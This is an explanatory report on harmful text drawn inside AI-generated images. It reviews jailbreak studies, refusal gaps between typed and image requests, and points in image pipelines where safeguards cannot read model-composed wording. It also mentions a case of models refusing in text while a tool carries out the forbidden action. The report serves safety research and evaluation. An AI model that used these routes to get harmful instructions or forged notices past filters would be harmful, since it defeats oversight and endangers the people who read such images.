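# Harmful written text inside AI-generated images

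## What is harmful text in a generated image, and why did it become a concern?

An image generator is an AI system that makes pictures from written descriptions. Since 2025, the generators in the most widely used chat assistants have been able to draw readable text as well as objects and scenes. A single picture can now hold several paragraphs, a numbered procedure or a labelled diagram. Harmful text in a generated image is text that could hurt someone, typically text that the same assistant would refuse to write in a typed reply.

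As a harmless example, suppose someone asks an assistant for a picture of a kitchen whiteboard that explains how to descale a kettle. The image shows a whiteboard with four numbered lines: half-fill the kettle with equal parts water and white vinegar, boil it, leave it for an hour, then empty it and rinse twice. The system added the vinegar, which the request didn't mention. Anyone who reads the picture learns how to descale a kettle, just as if the assistant had typed the steps.

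Now suppose the steps on the whiteboard explain how to make a poison. A chatbot would refuse to type them. But the rest of the picture can still show an ordinary kitchen, so a filter that looks for blood, nudity or weapons would detect nothing harmful. The worry is partly that the rules a model has learned for typed replies may not apply to its pictures, and partly that providers' image filters may ignore writing.

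Most of the systems discussed here are native image generators, which are either part of a conversational model that handles both text and pictures or controlled directly by one. The best-known examples are ChatGPT Images and Google's Gemini image models, known as Nano Banana. Text rendering is the engineering term for drawing legible letters and words.

### Drawn harm and written harm

For years, people who tested image generators for safety looked mainly at what a picture shows, such as a violent or sexual scene. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this depictive harm and contrasts it with inscriptive harm, where the scene is unremarkable but the writing inside it is harmful. Plainer names for these are drawn harm and written harm.

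A generator must be much more precise to produce harmful text than to produce a harmful picture. A violent scene is still violent if a hand is misshapen, but instructions with a wrong quantity or an illegible step may be useless, or dangerous to whoever follows them. Harmful text in images therefore caused little concern until generators could spell words correctly.

Harmful text in generated images includes instructions, threats, fraudulent notices and hateful slogans, which cause harm in different ways. Instructions are dangerous because of what readers can do with them, threats and slurs hurt the people who read them, and a fake bank notice deceives its reader. AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests for testing chatbots, makes a similar distinction between "harmful behaviors", which are requests for procedures, and "harmful strings", which are toxic utterances. *TYPO* (Xie, Zeng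 and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to images.

Harmful writing can't always be separated from harmful drawing. *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studies pictures in which the scene and the sign in it are each harmless, but together make a hateful or dangerous message. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does not separate the two and instead sorts pictures by five functions: helping someone carry out a harmful action, fabricating evidence, imitating a digital interface, looking authoritative, and making harmful content persuasive. Words matter to all of these, but so does layout. Formatting makes a forged record more credible, and arrows in a diagram can make a procedure easier to follow than sentences would. The numbers from that study therefore cover more than written harm.

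### Supplied text and composed text

It also matters who wrote the words. Supplied text is wording that the user includes in the request and the generator only copies into the picture. For example, to demonstrate the lettering of its December 2025 image model, OpenAI gave the model a complete announcement and asked for a photograph of a newspaper that carried it, with every number preserved.

Composed text is wording that the system wrote itself, like the line about vinegar. It may contain information the user did not have. The possibilities widened in April 2026, when OpenAI gave its generator a "thinking mode". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the system can search the web and turn a basic request into a well-researched picture. (A system card is a document in which a provider describes a model's risks and the safety tests it ran.)

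For instructions, this distinction decides whether the picture reveals anything new to the user. Someone who types out a recipe for a poison and gets it back in chalk lettering learns nothing new. Only text composed by the model can give the user uplift, which means the ability to cause more harm than they could without it, and only if the text is accurate. However, a user who already has the recipe might want a poster to pass it on, and the people who read the poster do learn something.

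The other kinds of written harm can occur even when the user supplies the text. The victim of a forged notice loses money no matter who drafted the wording. The generator makes the notice look authentic by adding the letterhead, typeface and creases in the paper. A finding that generators readily copy abusive or fraudulent text is therefore evidence of a risk of deception and abuse, but it is almost irrelevant to whether they can show people how to build weapons.

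In many requests, the user supplies some of the text, such as a title or an outline, and the system writes the rest. Xie and colleagues warn that a model may elaborate on harmful content in the request. Researchers also differ on which text to include. Ying and colleagues restrict their definition to text that the generator composes, while the signs in the study by Liu and colleagues displayed supplied text. When a judge counts a picture as harmful because it displays the user's own sentence, the experiment measures whether the model copies harmful text, which is weak evidence about what anyone could learn from the picture.

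### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A refusal is a system's decision not to do what the user asked. An assistant that makes pictures can refuse at several points. The conversational model may decline to start the image generator, a prompt check may reject the request before the generator makes an image, or an image check may reject the finished picture before the user sees it. Some image checks examine the picture directly. Others use optical character recognition (OCR) software to extract text from the picture, then run that text through a filter for typed language. Users see only a picture or a rejection, so independent researchers often cannot tell which safeguard acted.

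A jailbreak is a request designed to make a model produce content that its safety rules prohibit. Researchers write jailbreaks to find weaknesses, and they usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that produce harmful output. Because checking thousands of images by hand is slow, they use another AI system, called a judge model, to decide whether each output is harmful.

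Liu and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 68.2% for OpenAI's DALL·E 3, but they counted only the 76.9% of requests that got past OpenAI's own filters. Over all requests, the rate is about 52%. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the pictures, and it agreed with human labels on 74.3% of a sample of 482. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, agreement fell to 53.9% on a sample split evenly between safe and unsafe pictures, where random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o's agreement with human volunteers was much higher in Ying and colleagues' study, at 92.5%, perhaps because a page of instructions is easier to grade than a message that depends on how a sign and a scene combine.

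The definition of a successful attack also varies between papers. Xie and colleagues have their judge score each picture from 0 to 5 for severity and actionability, and count scores above a cut-off as successes. Ying and colleagues use a yes-or-no verdict and let the attacker revise a failed request up to twice. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same generator.

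Two numbers measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly blocks. Zhu and colleagues tested filters on 500 harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones in the same visual formats. In that test, a filter that caught 100 of the harmful pictures would have a recall of 20%, and if it also blocked 2 of the harmless ones, its false positive rate would be 1%. Recall alone can be misleading because a filter that blocks every picture has a recall of 100%.

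### From garbled lettering to whole pages

Early image generators could not write. They produced misspellings, distorted letters and layouts that no one could read, as Xie and colleagues recount.

By 2024, image generators could sometimes write short slogans. Liu and colleagues asked nine generators for scenes that contained a sign with a given phrase, then used OCR to check the spelling. DALL·E 3 did best, but it got the whole phrase right only about 10% of the time and part of it about half the time. Several open models almost never got a whole phrase right. The generators that spelled better also tended to produce more harmful pictures, and Safe Latent Diffusion was the safest in the test mainly because it spelled poorly.

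In February 2025, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues found in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* that newer open generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, would draw insults, racial slurs and sexually explicit terms into otherwise attractive pictures. They called this a "novel threat". The offensive words were still supplied in the request, and there were few of them.

The amount of text in generated images then grew quickly, largely because developers tied generators more closely to language models. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and advertised that it could reliably put text into pictures. Google released Nano Banana Pro on November 20, 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) said clean lettering "had been a thorny problem for years" and that users were impressed by diagrams and infographics that made sense.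 OpenAI's December 2025 model handled smaller and denser text, and Images 2.0 followed in April 2026 with dense text and better general knowledge. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, listed improvements in the accuracy and layout of infographics.

For instructions, accuracy is the most important part of this history. A page of nonsense text is a nuisance, but a generator that can produce a correct page on a subject the user knows nothing about is a source of information and has to meet the standards that people apply to chatbots.

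### Who described the problem first

In July 2026 Xie and colleagues reported that commercial systems may refuse to write a harmful text yet allow the same content as readable text in a picture. They called this a "previously unreported safety vulnerability", but it had been partly reported in April 2026, when Ying and colleagues defined inscriptive jailbreaks and tested seven generators for them. On April 21, 2026, OpenAI published the system card for Images 2.0, which covers tests of whether pictures such as infographics could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results, and OpenAI added safeguards specific to images.

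OpenAI had named the hazard sixteen months before Xie and colleagues announced it. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, published on March 25, 2025, listed the rendering of text and instructional diagrams among the new capabilities that brought new risks. It said that without safety controls, the system could "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons". OpenAI was already testing for the problem in a category called "instructions for illicit activities", though only 25 of the examples came from human testers and the other 309 were generated automatically.

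The July paper's direct comparison seems new. The researchers gave one model the same harmful requests twice, asking once for a typed answer and once for a picture. Independent measurement of long passages of harmful text in images also began in 2026. When Ying and colleagues looked for test requests, they found that existing safety benchmarks for image generators concentrated on harmful imagery, so they borrowed two lists that other researchers had made for text chatbots.

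A separate literature covers the reverse problem, in which someone hides a harmful request inside an image and gives the image to a model to read. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example.

### How many pictures people make

Image generators are very widely used. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), dated September 8, reported more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT Images and the company's image models for developers. By November 4, the figure was 4 billion a week, or more than half a billion a day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). These totals cover all kinds of images, so they are only an upper limit on the number that contain writing.

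At this volume, even tiny rates produce large counts. If one picture in a million contained harmful instructions, there would be 4,000 such pictures a week. Filtering errors would also add up. Nearly all of the 4 billion pictures are presumably harmless, so an image check with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly block about 4 million of them every week.

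## Where do the words in the picture come from?

The words in a generated picture can come from the user, the chat model or the image model. Words from the user or the chat model exist as text before the picture is made, so a text filter can check them. If the image model writes the words, there may be no text to check until the picture exists.

### Why early generators could not spell

An image generator from 2022 typically had two main parts. A text encoder, a kind of language model, turned the request into lists of numbers, and a second network drew a picture from those numbers. Most encoders never received the letters in the request, because software first split it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaced each token with an ID number. "Kettle" might become, say, number 31,480. That number doesn't show that the word has a double t. After training on billions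 of sentences, the encoder would associate the number with boiling and tea, which was enough for the generator to draw a kettle but not to draw a whiteboard with "kettle" written on it.

In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) measured how much spelling the encoders had learned. They trained models to spell single words but left the encoders unchanged, so the scores reflected what the encoders already contained. With T5-XXL, the encoder in Google's Imagen generator, the model spelled only 66% of the most common English words correctly. With ByT5-XXL, an encoder that receives individual bytes (roughly one per English letter), it spelled 98% correctly. T5-XXL did slightly better on moderately common words than on the most common ones, probably because a very common word is usually a single token, while a less common one breaks into pieces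 that give some clue to its spelling. Like Imagen, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion used encoders that did not receive individual letters.

The researchers then trained several generators with different encoders and asked each for signs with one word on them. Generators with letter-level encoders beat existing systems by more than 30 percentage points on rare words, but those that relied only on letters followed the rest of the request less well. Adding a small letter-level encoder to the ordinary one solved this and made the encoder less than 5% bigger.

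In a sample of 100 pictures from the training set, about 71 contained text, so a shortage of such pictures doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Besides misspelling words, Imagen drew misshapen letters and made more mistakes as the text got longer. Better encoders could fix a word on a sign, but a page also needs columns, line breaks and a reading order.

### What changed

Several things improved at about the same time, and it is hard to say how much each contributed, because the leading companies publish little about how they train their image models.

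Developers began to train generators directly on lettering and layout. *TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods in published model designs. Some developers give the model information about letter shapes, and some train it on paragraphs and page templates.

Developers also tied image generators to large language models. Liu, Garrette and colleagues had already found a hint that this would help. PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, also received tokens instead of letters, yet it spelled over 99% of English words correctly after seeing 20 examples. A model that large can apparently learn spelling from web text alone. Google built Nano Banana Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, its most advanced language model at the time. Nano Banana 2 can output both text and pictures, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026).

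*HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes an open model that works directly on pixels and has no separate text encoder. Its developers credit this design for its accurate letters. Many other generators draw a compressed version of the picture and then expand it, which can blur thin strokes. However, combining text and pictures in one model is not enough to produce accurate lettering. Janus-Pro, an earlier model that also handles both, scored 0.019 out of 1 on a test of longer texts, while HiDream scored 0.979.

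Most recently, some systems have begun to reason and search before they draw. Nano Banana Pro launched with a reasoning step and access to Google Search, according to The Decoder's *Google's latest image model Nano Banana Pro*. OpenAI's thinking mode, released five months later, can also check its own pictures, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*. Reasoning and search probably affect the content of the text more than how well the model draws it. They raised Nano Banana 2's score for factual infographics in Google DeepMind's ratings from 1074 to 1114. This is a modest gain, since a 40-point lead on the usual chess-style scale means winning about 56% of comparisons.

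### The kettle whiteboard, step by step

Neither OpenAI nor Google has published a full description of how a request becomes a picture, so parts of this account are inferences from their documentation. This section traces the word "vinegar", which the user in the kettle example never typed.

The user's request for the whiteboard is ordinary text, so a prompt check can cover all of it. OpenAI uses a language model for this check in Images 2.5. But the check can assess only the topic, because the request doesn't contain the instructions. If the user had supplied all four lines, the check could have covered every word that would appear on the whiteboard.

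In ChatGPT, the image generator is a tool, which the chat model next calls by sending it a text instruction. The chat model may pass on the request unchanged or rewrite it in more detail. OpenAI's second safeguard is a monitor that checks all the text and images going into the tool. If the chat model has written out the four lines for the whiteboard, the instruction contains "vinegar" and the monitor can check it. If the instruction only asks for "four handwritten steps for descaling a kettle", the word still hasn't been written anywhere.

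A thinking mode adds a reasoning stage, which may come before or after the instruction. Language models usually reason in text, so a draft of the four lines could exist at this stage, and a monitor could in principle read it even if the user never sees it. OpenAI's description of its live checks covers the request, the inputs to the tool and the finished picture, but does not mention the reasoning. It is also unclear how much of the wording a model settles at this stage. Google's *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana)*, a 2025 guide for developers, describes the thinking process as refining the picture's composition. CometAPI, which resells access to Google's models, says in its documentation that thinking produces interim images. If so, part of the draft may never exist as text.

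Next, the image model turns the instruction into lists of numbers, then turns those into a picture over many rounds of calculation. If the image model itself adds the vinegar, it does so here. At this point the word is a pattern spread across many internal values. OCR can't read it because there is no picture yet, and a text filter can't because there is no text. The current version of Google's guide, *Nano Banana image generation*, counts a picture from Nano Banana 2.1 as 1,120 to 2,520 tokens, depending on the resolution, but these tokens represent an image and don't spell out words. Researchers can sometimes train software to interpret a model's internal values, but OpenAI's system cards for its image models do not describe a safeguard that does this.

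Finally, in the finished picture, "vinegar" is a row of dark strokes on a white background. A person can read it at a glance, but the file is a grid of colour values, so an image check can read the word only if it uses OCR or a model that can read pictures. OpenAI's monitor takes in pictures as well as text, and it also examines the finished picture. If the image model composed the wording, this is the only point at which any of these safeguards could read it before the picture reaches the user.

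### Wording that exists as text and wording that doesn't

The difference between the two kinds of system is easiest to see by tracking that one word.

| Stage | The chat model writes out every word | The image model fills in the wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's request | No "vinegar" | No "vinegar" |
| Reasoning, if any | May appear as text | No "vinegar" |
| Instruction to the image tool | Appears as text | No "vinegar" |
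| Inside the image model | Internal values | Internal values |
| Finished picture | Pixels | Pixels |

A provider whose system works like the middle column can run its ordinary text filters on the wording before the image model starts drawing. In the right-hand column, the provider has to rely on the topic of the request and on the image check. A system could also combine the two, with the chat model writing the title of an infographic and the image model writing the small print.

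It isn't publicly known which of these happens in ChatGPT or Gemini, and it may vary from one request to the next. Google's guide for developers says Gemini works best if they generate the text first and then ask for an image containing it, which suggests that Gemini can also do both at once, but less well. One of the guide's sample prompts asks the model to search for reactions to a product launch, write a short article about them and return a photo of the article in a magazine. Another asks for an infographic that explains photosynthesis as a recipe, without giving the text. The Decoder got a humorous infographic about a "Grey Alien" from a one-sentence prompt. The system clearly composed the wording in such cases, but Google doesn't say whether the system wrote it as text before making the image.

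The best evidence that an image model can compose its own wording comes from a safety test of Images 2.5. OpenAI took biology and cybersecurity questions from its language-model tests and told the image model to draw a picture containing its working and a final answer. Graders looked only at the answer in the picture. The test would have little point if the model could only copy words it was given. But the test doesn't rule out a hidden text stage, because OpenAI doesn't say whether any written reasoning came before the drawing.

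A coding model can also make a picture by writing a program that draws it, and the program has to contain every word in the picture as text. A text filter could therefore check the program before anyone runs it. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of very difficult picture requests, includes coding models alongside ordinary image generators.

Providers could get some of the same benefit by requiring the chat model to write out all the wording. They would still need to check the picture, because image models sometimes change words as they copy them.

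### How accurately current models write

On older tests, the best models have little room left to improve. LongText-Bench gives a model a passage to draw and scores the result from 0 to 1. According to *HiDream-O1-Image*, the first GPT Image model scored 0.956 in English but only 0.619 in Chinese, while GPT Image 2, from April 2026, scored about 0.96 in both. Nano Banana 2 scored 0.980 in English. These scores are weak evidence of how well models draw full pages, because most of the passages have fewer than 100 characters, according to *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open model that does well on the test.

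Another common test, CVTG-2K, requires two to five separate pieces of text in one scene, such as a street or an advertisement. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports that its model drew 89.2% of words correctly with two pieces of text and 85.7% with five. GPT Image 2 averaged 90.0% and Nano Banana 2 averaged 78.8%, so which of these two models scores higher depends on the test.

Help from a language model also seems to improve the lettering, even when the user supplies the words. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes an image system that works with language-model agents. The system scored 89.63 out of 100 on CVTG-2K with agents from the developers' Nemotron family and 92.53 with GPT-6 agents.

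*TextCanvasBench*, from November 2026, is a much harder test. It has 1,600 requests for things like infographics, slides and menus. Half of them require more than 240 characters, and the longest requires 8,423. Its overall ranking of nine models nearly matched a ranking by human raters, which was not true of the older tests. These are some of the scores for English prompts, out of 100.

| Model | Letter shapes | Complete text | Layout and style | Meaning |
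| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Image 2 | 97.7 | 70.8 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 95.5 | 66.1 | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 94.7 | 64.1 | 95.6 | 91.3 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.5 | 80.4 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 71.0 | 12.8 | 51.5 | 17.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 50.1 | 5.9 | 36.4 | 7.8 |

The bottom two are open 2024 models from the same families that Kumar and colleagues found would draw slurs. Evidently, a model can write an insult even if it is nearly useless for a page of text.

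The best models' scores for complete text look surprisingly low. Software transcribes the whole picture, compares it with the required text, and deducts points for anything missing, altered, repeated or added, so a score of 70.8 doesn't mean that three words in ten are wrong. The score for meaning mostly measures whether the facts in the text survived, with the right numbers, units and labels, and GPT Image 2's score is close to perfect. Most of the points it lost for complete text probably made no difference to what a reader would learn, and some may reflect transcription errors, since dense pages are hard for software to read. The score for meaning is more relevant for judging whether harmful instructions would be usable.

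Zhaoqianqian and colleagues also tested whether models still get important facts right when there is more text around them. They chose 12 scenes with four key facts each, then increased the amount of text from about 256 characters to about 1,024, or very roughly 200 English words. Across all the pictures, GPT Image 2 got 189 of 192 facts right and Nano Banana Pro got 191. Accuracy on the same facts fell more for weaker models as text was added, by 12.6 percentage points for Seedream 5.0 Pro and 22.9 for Boogu, although these estimates are rough because they come from only 12 scenes.

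The mistakes were often in legible text. Seedream changed a storage capacity of 2 TB to 2 KB and, on a menu, a price per skewer to a price per portion. Boogu drew the right percentages for economic growth but labelled them as inflation. Such errors are harder to notice than garbled letters because the lettering looks normal.

All three of these benchmarks supply the wording, so they measure how well a model copies text, not how well it composes it. *GenOlympiad* comes closer to testing composition, because it also covers world knowledge and problems that the model must work out before drawing. Nano Banana Pro scored highest among the commercial image models, with only 23.9 out of 100 under strict marking and 40.0 under lenient marking. GPT Image 2.5 did about as well as Nano Banana 2, which scored 12.4 and 25.4. The scores are low partly because the benchmark deliberately uses requests at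 the limit of what models can do.

### Are the providers' stated limits out of date?

When Google launched Nano Banana Pro, it advertised legible text "from a short tagline to a long paragraph", according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Nano Banana Pro AI Image Generator With Improved Text Capabilities* (2025). But the model's own card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), lists text rendering among the known limitations and describes it as "poor in small text (often blurry in 1k model), long paragraphs, page length". ("1k" refers to pictures about 1,000 pixels across.) The February 2026 card for Nano Banana 2 and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), the June card for a cheaper model, include the same warning.

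Google has since released Nano Banana 2.1, and its developer guide claims better text rendering. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model began to reach users of the Google Pics app on November 16. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't list any limits on text, but they are safety documents, so this is weak evidence that no limits exist. OpenAI's *New ChatGPT Images is here*, about the previous model, admits that "results remain imperfect".

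For long paragraphs, the warning looks out of date, at least for the best models. Nano Banana Pro, the model the original warning was about, got 191 of 192 facts right in pictures with up to about 1,000 characters of text. OpenAI may be further ahead. In Google DeepMind's own comparison from June, its GPT Image 2 scored 1178 for editing text in pictures, against 1107 for Nano Banana 2.

The legibility of small text depends partly on resolution. The warning about blur applies mainly to pictures about 1,000 pixels across, and several of Google's models can now produce ones about 4,000 pixels across.

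Full pages are harder to judge because a typed page has about 2,500 characters, and *TextCanvasBench* groups all texts above 300 characters together when it reports the effect of length. All three models in that comparison copied text less accurately in this group than in the one below it, though GPT Image 2's accuracy fell less than that of the two open models. Neither *TextCanvasBench* nor *GenOlympiad* reports results for the newest models, Nano Banana 2.1 and OpenAI's Images 2.6, so full pages may already be more reliable than these scores suggest. Many harmful instructions would not need a full page. The four lines on the kettle whiteboard total about 100 characters.

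## Does asking for a picture change what a model refuses?

Asking for a picture probably does change what a model refuses, at least for some models and some requests, but it is hard to say by how much. The most direct experiment found a large difference, but some of it probably comes from how the researchers worded the two requests.

### The 43.8-point gap

Xie and colleagues sorted 400 harmful requests from AdvBench into eight categories and sent two versions of each to a preview version of Nano Banana 2, which can reply with text or an image. One version asked for text only and the other for an image. The researchers recorded each response as a refusal or compliance. The model complied more often with the image version in all eight categories, by 43.8 percentage points on average.

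With 400 requests, a gap that large can't be due to chance. Using one model for both formats was also a good choice, because a gap between a chat model and a separate image model could come from the models rather than the format. But the typed replies came from an image model, so they don't show what Google's ordinary chat models would refuse.

The bigger problem is that the two versions called for different things. The picture version called for an image containing only the words of the request. Given the text version of "Explain how to descale a kettle", a model will probably type out the steps. A model that follows the picture version literally will draw that sentence and nothing else. Both responses count as compliance, but only the typed steps explain anything. If the request were about poison, a model could sensibly refuse the text version and allow the picture version.

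Some of the 43.8 points may therefore come from pictures that repeat a harmful question without answering it. Scoring each response as refusal or compliance doesn't distinguish those pictures from ones that contain instructions. Some pictures may well have contained more than the request, since image models sometimes elaborate.

Another study of the same model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Ying and colleagues sent it 50 AdvBench requests and counted a success only if the picture contained harmful text relevant to the request. They got 30%. In the study above, the model must have complied with at least 43.8% of the picture requests, because compliance with the text version can't be below zero. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Ying and colleagues used a small sample and didn't ask for words in the picture. Still, the lower figure is what one would expect if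 many of the compliant pictures showed only the request.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would change the format while keeping the task the same. Two tasks (copying and answering) and two formats (text and image) give four combinations. For the kettle, a compliant model would produce the following.

| Task | Typed reply | Picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the request | The sentence "Explain how to descale a kettle" | The same sentence, drawn |
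| Answer the request | Four steps | The same four steps, drawn |

Xie and colleagues in effect compared the bottom-left cell of this table with the top-right cell, but the effect of the format is the difference between cells in the same row. The bottom row matters most for dangerous instructions, and the top row matters more for slurs and threats.

Researchers would also have to score both formats the same way. They could transcribe the pictures and give the judge model only the transcripts, to hide which texts came from images.

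Each request should go to the model several times, because refusals are partly random. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) resubmitted 300 requests that had produced no picture the first time on GPT Image 2, and 49 of them produced one. Testing harmless requests in both formats would show whether a model is more cautious in one of them overall. Ideally the test would also record which safeguard caused each refusal, but usually only the provider can see that.

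### Other comparisons of typed and drawn output

Two benchmarks from spring 2026 compare typed answers with pictures across many models. Most of the harmful pictures show harm, such as violence, in drawings rather than in words, so the benchmarks provide only indirect evidence about written text.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,802 harmful scenarios covering seven combinations of input and output. Given text-only requests, GPT-5 produced harmful output 6.2% of the time when asked for text and 26.4% when asked for a picture. For Gemini 2.5, the figures were 36.4% and 44.0%. Nine of the ten open models that handled both formats also produced harmful output more often when asked for pictures, mostly by about 10 to 17 percentage points.

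These gaps are smaller than 43.8 points. The text and picture scenarios came from separate sets with different categories of harm, so one set may have been harder to refuse. The Gemini figures also come from two different models, Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures.

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts explicit refusals separately from harmful output. The open models that could draw refused none of the unsafe picture requests, while the most cautious of them refused about 52% of malicious requests for text. Even so, these models did not always produce more harm in pictures than in text. Emu3 gave unsafe typed answers 80.8% of the time and unsafe pictures only 15.4% of the time. A model that never refuses can still produce a harmless picture because it misunderstood the request or drew it badly.

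The two benchmarks give opposite results even for the same model. In Lee and colleagues' test, Janus-Pro's rate of harmful output was 64.1% for pictures and 50.3% for text. In Peng and colleagues' test, it was 19.7% for pictures and 34.0% for text. The choice of requests can apparently reverse the result, so a higher rate of harmful pictures is weak evidence that the format caused the difference, unless both formats received the same requests.

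### How often plain requests succeed

Researchers can also measure how often image generators produce harmful text when someone asks for it openly. This shows whether the generators refuse at all, but not whether asking for a picture changes what they refuse, because there is no typed version to compare with. Xie and colleagues used requests from AdvBench and StrongREJECT, another list for testing chatbots. Ying and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench and 100 from MaliciousInstruct, which covers topics such as sabotage, theft and defamation.

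| Model | Xie and colleagues: AdvBench | Xie and colleagues: StrongREJECT | Ying and colleagues: AdvBench | Ying and colleagues: MaliciousInstruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Image 2 | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT Image 1.5 | – | – | 24% | 21% |
| GPT Image 1 | – | – | 26% | 19% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 12% | 15% | 26% | 21% |
| Nano Banana 2 | – | – | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen-Image-2 | 10% | 9% | – | – |
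| Qwen-Image | – | – | 32% | 25% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 29% | 34% | – | – |
| Seedream 4.5 | – | – | 34% | 28% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | – | – | 27–34% across both lists | – |

HunyuanImage-3.0 scored 34% on AdvBench and 27% on MaliciousInstruct. When researchers used software to refine the requests automatically, the success rate rose above 90% on all four commercial models in Xie and colleagues' study and averaged 65.6% across the seven models in Ying and colleagues' study. Those rates reflect determined attackers, and they are weak evidence about the effect of asking for a picture unless someone puts the same effort into getting typed answers.

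Some of the variation in the table comes from differences between the models. GPT Image 2 is newer than the other two OpenAI models, and OpenAI released it with extra safeguards for images. Its average harm score in Xie and colleagues' test was 0.00 out of 5, so it apparently rejected every request.

Success rates also depend on the judge and the cut-off. Nano Banana Pro is the only model in the table with results from both studies, and on AdvBench it scored 12% in one and 26% in the other. Chance may explain part of the difference, since 26% is only 13 requests out of 50. But Xie and colleagues also used a high cut-off, counting only pictures that their judge scored at 4 or more. Seedream 5.0 Lite averaged 2.93 on AdvBench even though only 29% of its pictures reached 4, so a lower cut-off would probably have raised its success rate a lot.

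Results vary with the list of requests, even within one study. All seven models that Ying and colleagues tested scored lower on MaliciousInstruct than on AdvBench. Xu and colleagues found a much larger effect when they asked four generators to put supplied statements on signs. They used 100 requests from the 2024 study of signs by Liu, Lai and colleagues and 100 openly hateful statements from the HateCheck list. These are the shares of requests that produced a picture.

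| Model | Signs from the 2024 study | Hateful statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Image 2 | 78% | 6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 98% | 19% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 95% | 97% |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 95% | 53% |

Many of the signs in the first list are harmful only in combination with the scene, which may be why they got through so easily. The second column shows that GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 refuse to copy most openly hateful sentences, so they don't generally fail to notice the words a user wants in a picture.

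A low success rate doesn't always mean that a model refused. The bare requests in both studies didn't ask for writing, so a generator could have drawn a scene with no useful text. This seems to have mattered little, because when Ying and colleagues asked for a written answer, the average success rate rose only from 29% to 31% on AdvBench and from 24% to 27% on MaliciousInstruct. A generator can also seem safe because it draws poorly. Of the 11 generators that Zhu and colleagues tested, Wan 2.7 Image refused least often, at 0.45%, but its pictures scored lowest for harm, and it was the worst at drawing what the request specified.

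### How reliable are the judges?

All these success rates depend on judge models. Ying and colleagues had GPT-4o transcribe the text in each picture and compare the transcript with the request. To check GPT-4o's verdicts, three volunteers who hadn't helped design the method judged a random subset of the pictures by the same criteria. Their majority verdict agreed with GPT-4o's 92.5% of the time, as mentioned earlier. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.85, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

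This is good agreement, but even a small error rate matters when successes are rare. If the judge mislabeled 7.5% of harmless pictures as harmful, a generator that produced only harmless pictures would appear to have a 7.5% success rate, a sizeable fraction of the 19% to 34% in the table. Harmful pictures mislabeled as harmless would offset some of this.

Xie and colleagues used GPT-5 as their judge and report that manual review agreed with it more than 95% of the time. Zhu and colleagues averaged the scores of three judge models. These averages ranked 300 pictures in nearly the same order as human raters did, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.94.

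The choice of judge can change the results. Peng and colleagues repeated their scoring with a judge about 30 times as large, and the overall share of unsafe responses rose from 23.3% to 31.2%. The share rose only from 21.7% to 22.2% for malicious text requests, but from 36.0% to 42.3% for edited images. If judges are less consistent on pictures than on text, a gap of a few points between the formats could come from the judge alone. A gap of 43.8 points is too large to come from the judge alone, but the judge in that experiment had an easier task, since it only had to recognise a refusal.

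The judges' agreement with volunteers also doesn't show that the instructions in a picture would work, because both could only say whether the text looked harmful.

### Why might a picture get through?

If there is a real gap, it may be because developers teach models to refuse mainly in typed conversations. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes safety training as standard for language and says that unsafe examples involving other media are much harder to collect. That paper is about harmful images and videos that people give to a model, so it supports this explanation only indirectly. It also found that the internal patterns behind refusals in text partly carry over to other media, which suggests that training on text helps somewhat with those media too.

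Tool use offers a closer parallel. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports cases in which a model refused a request in its typed reply while calling a tool that carried out the forbidden action. Even with instructions that stressed safety, this happened in 1.0% to 31.3% of typed refusals, depending on the model. ChatGPT's image generator is also a tool, so the same weakness could in principle affect pictures, but the study doesn't show how often this happens with image tools.

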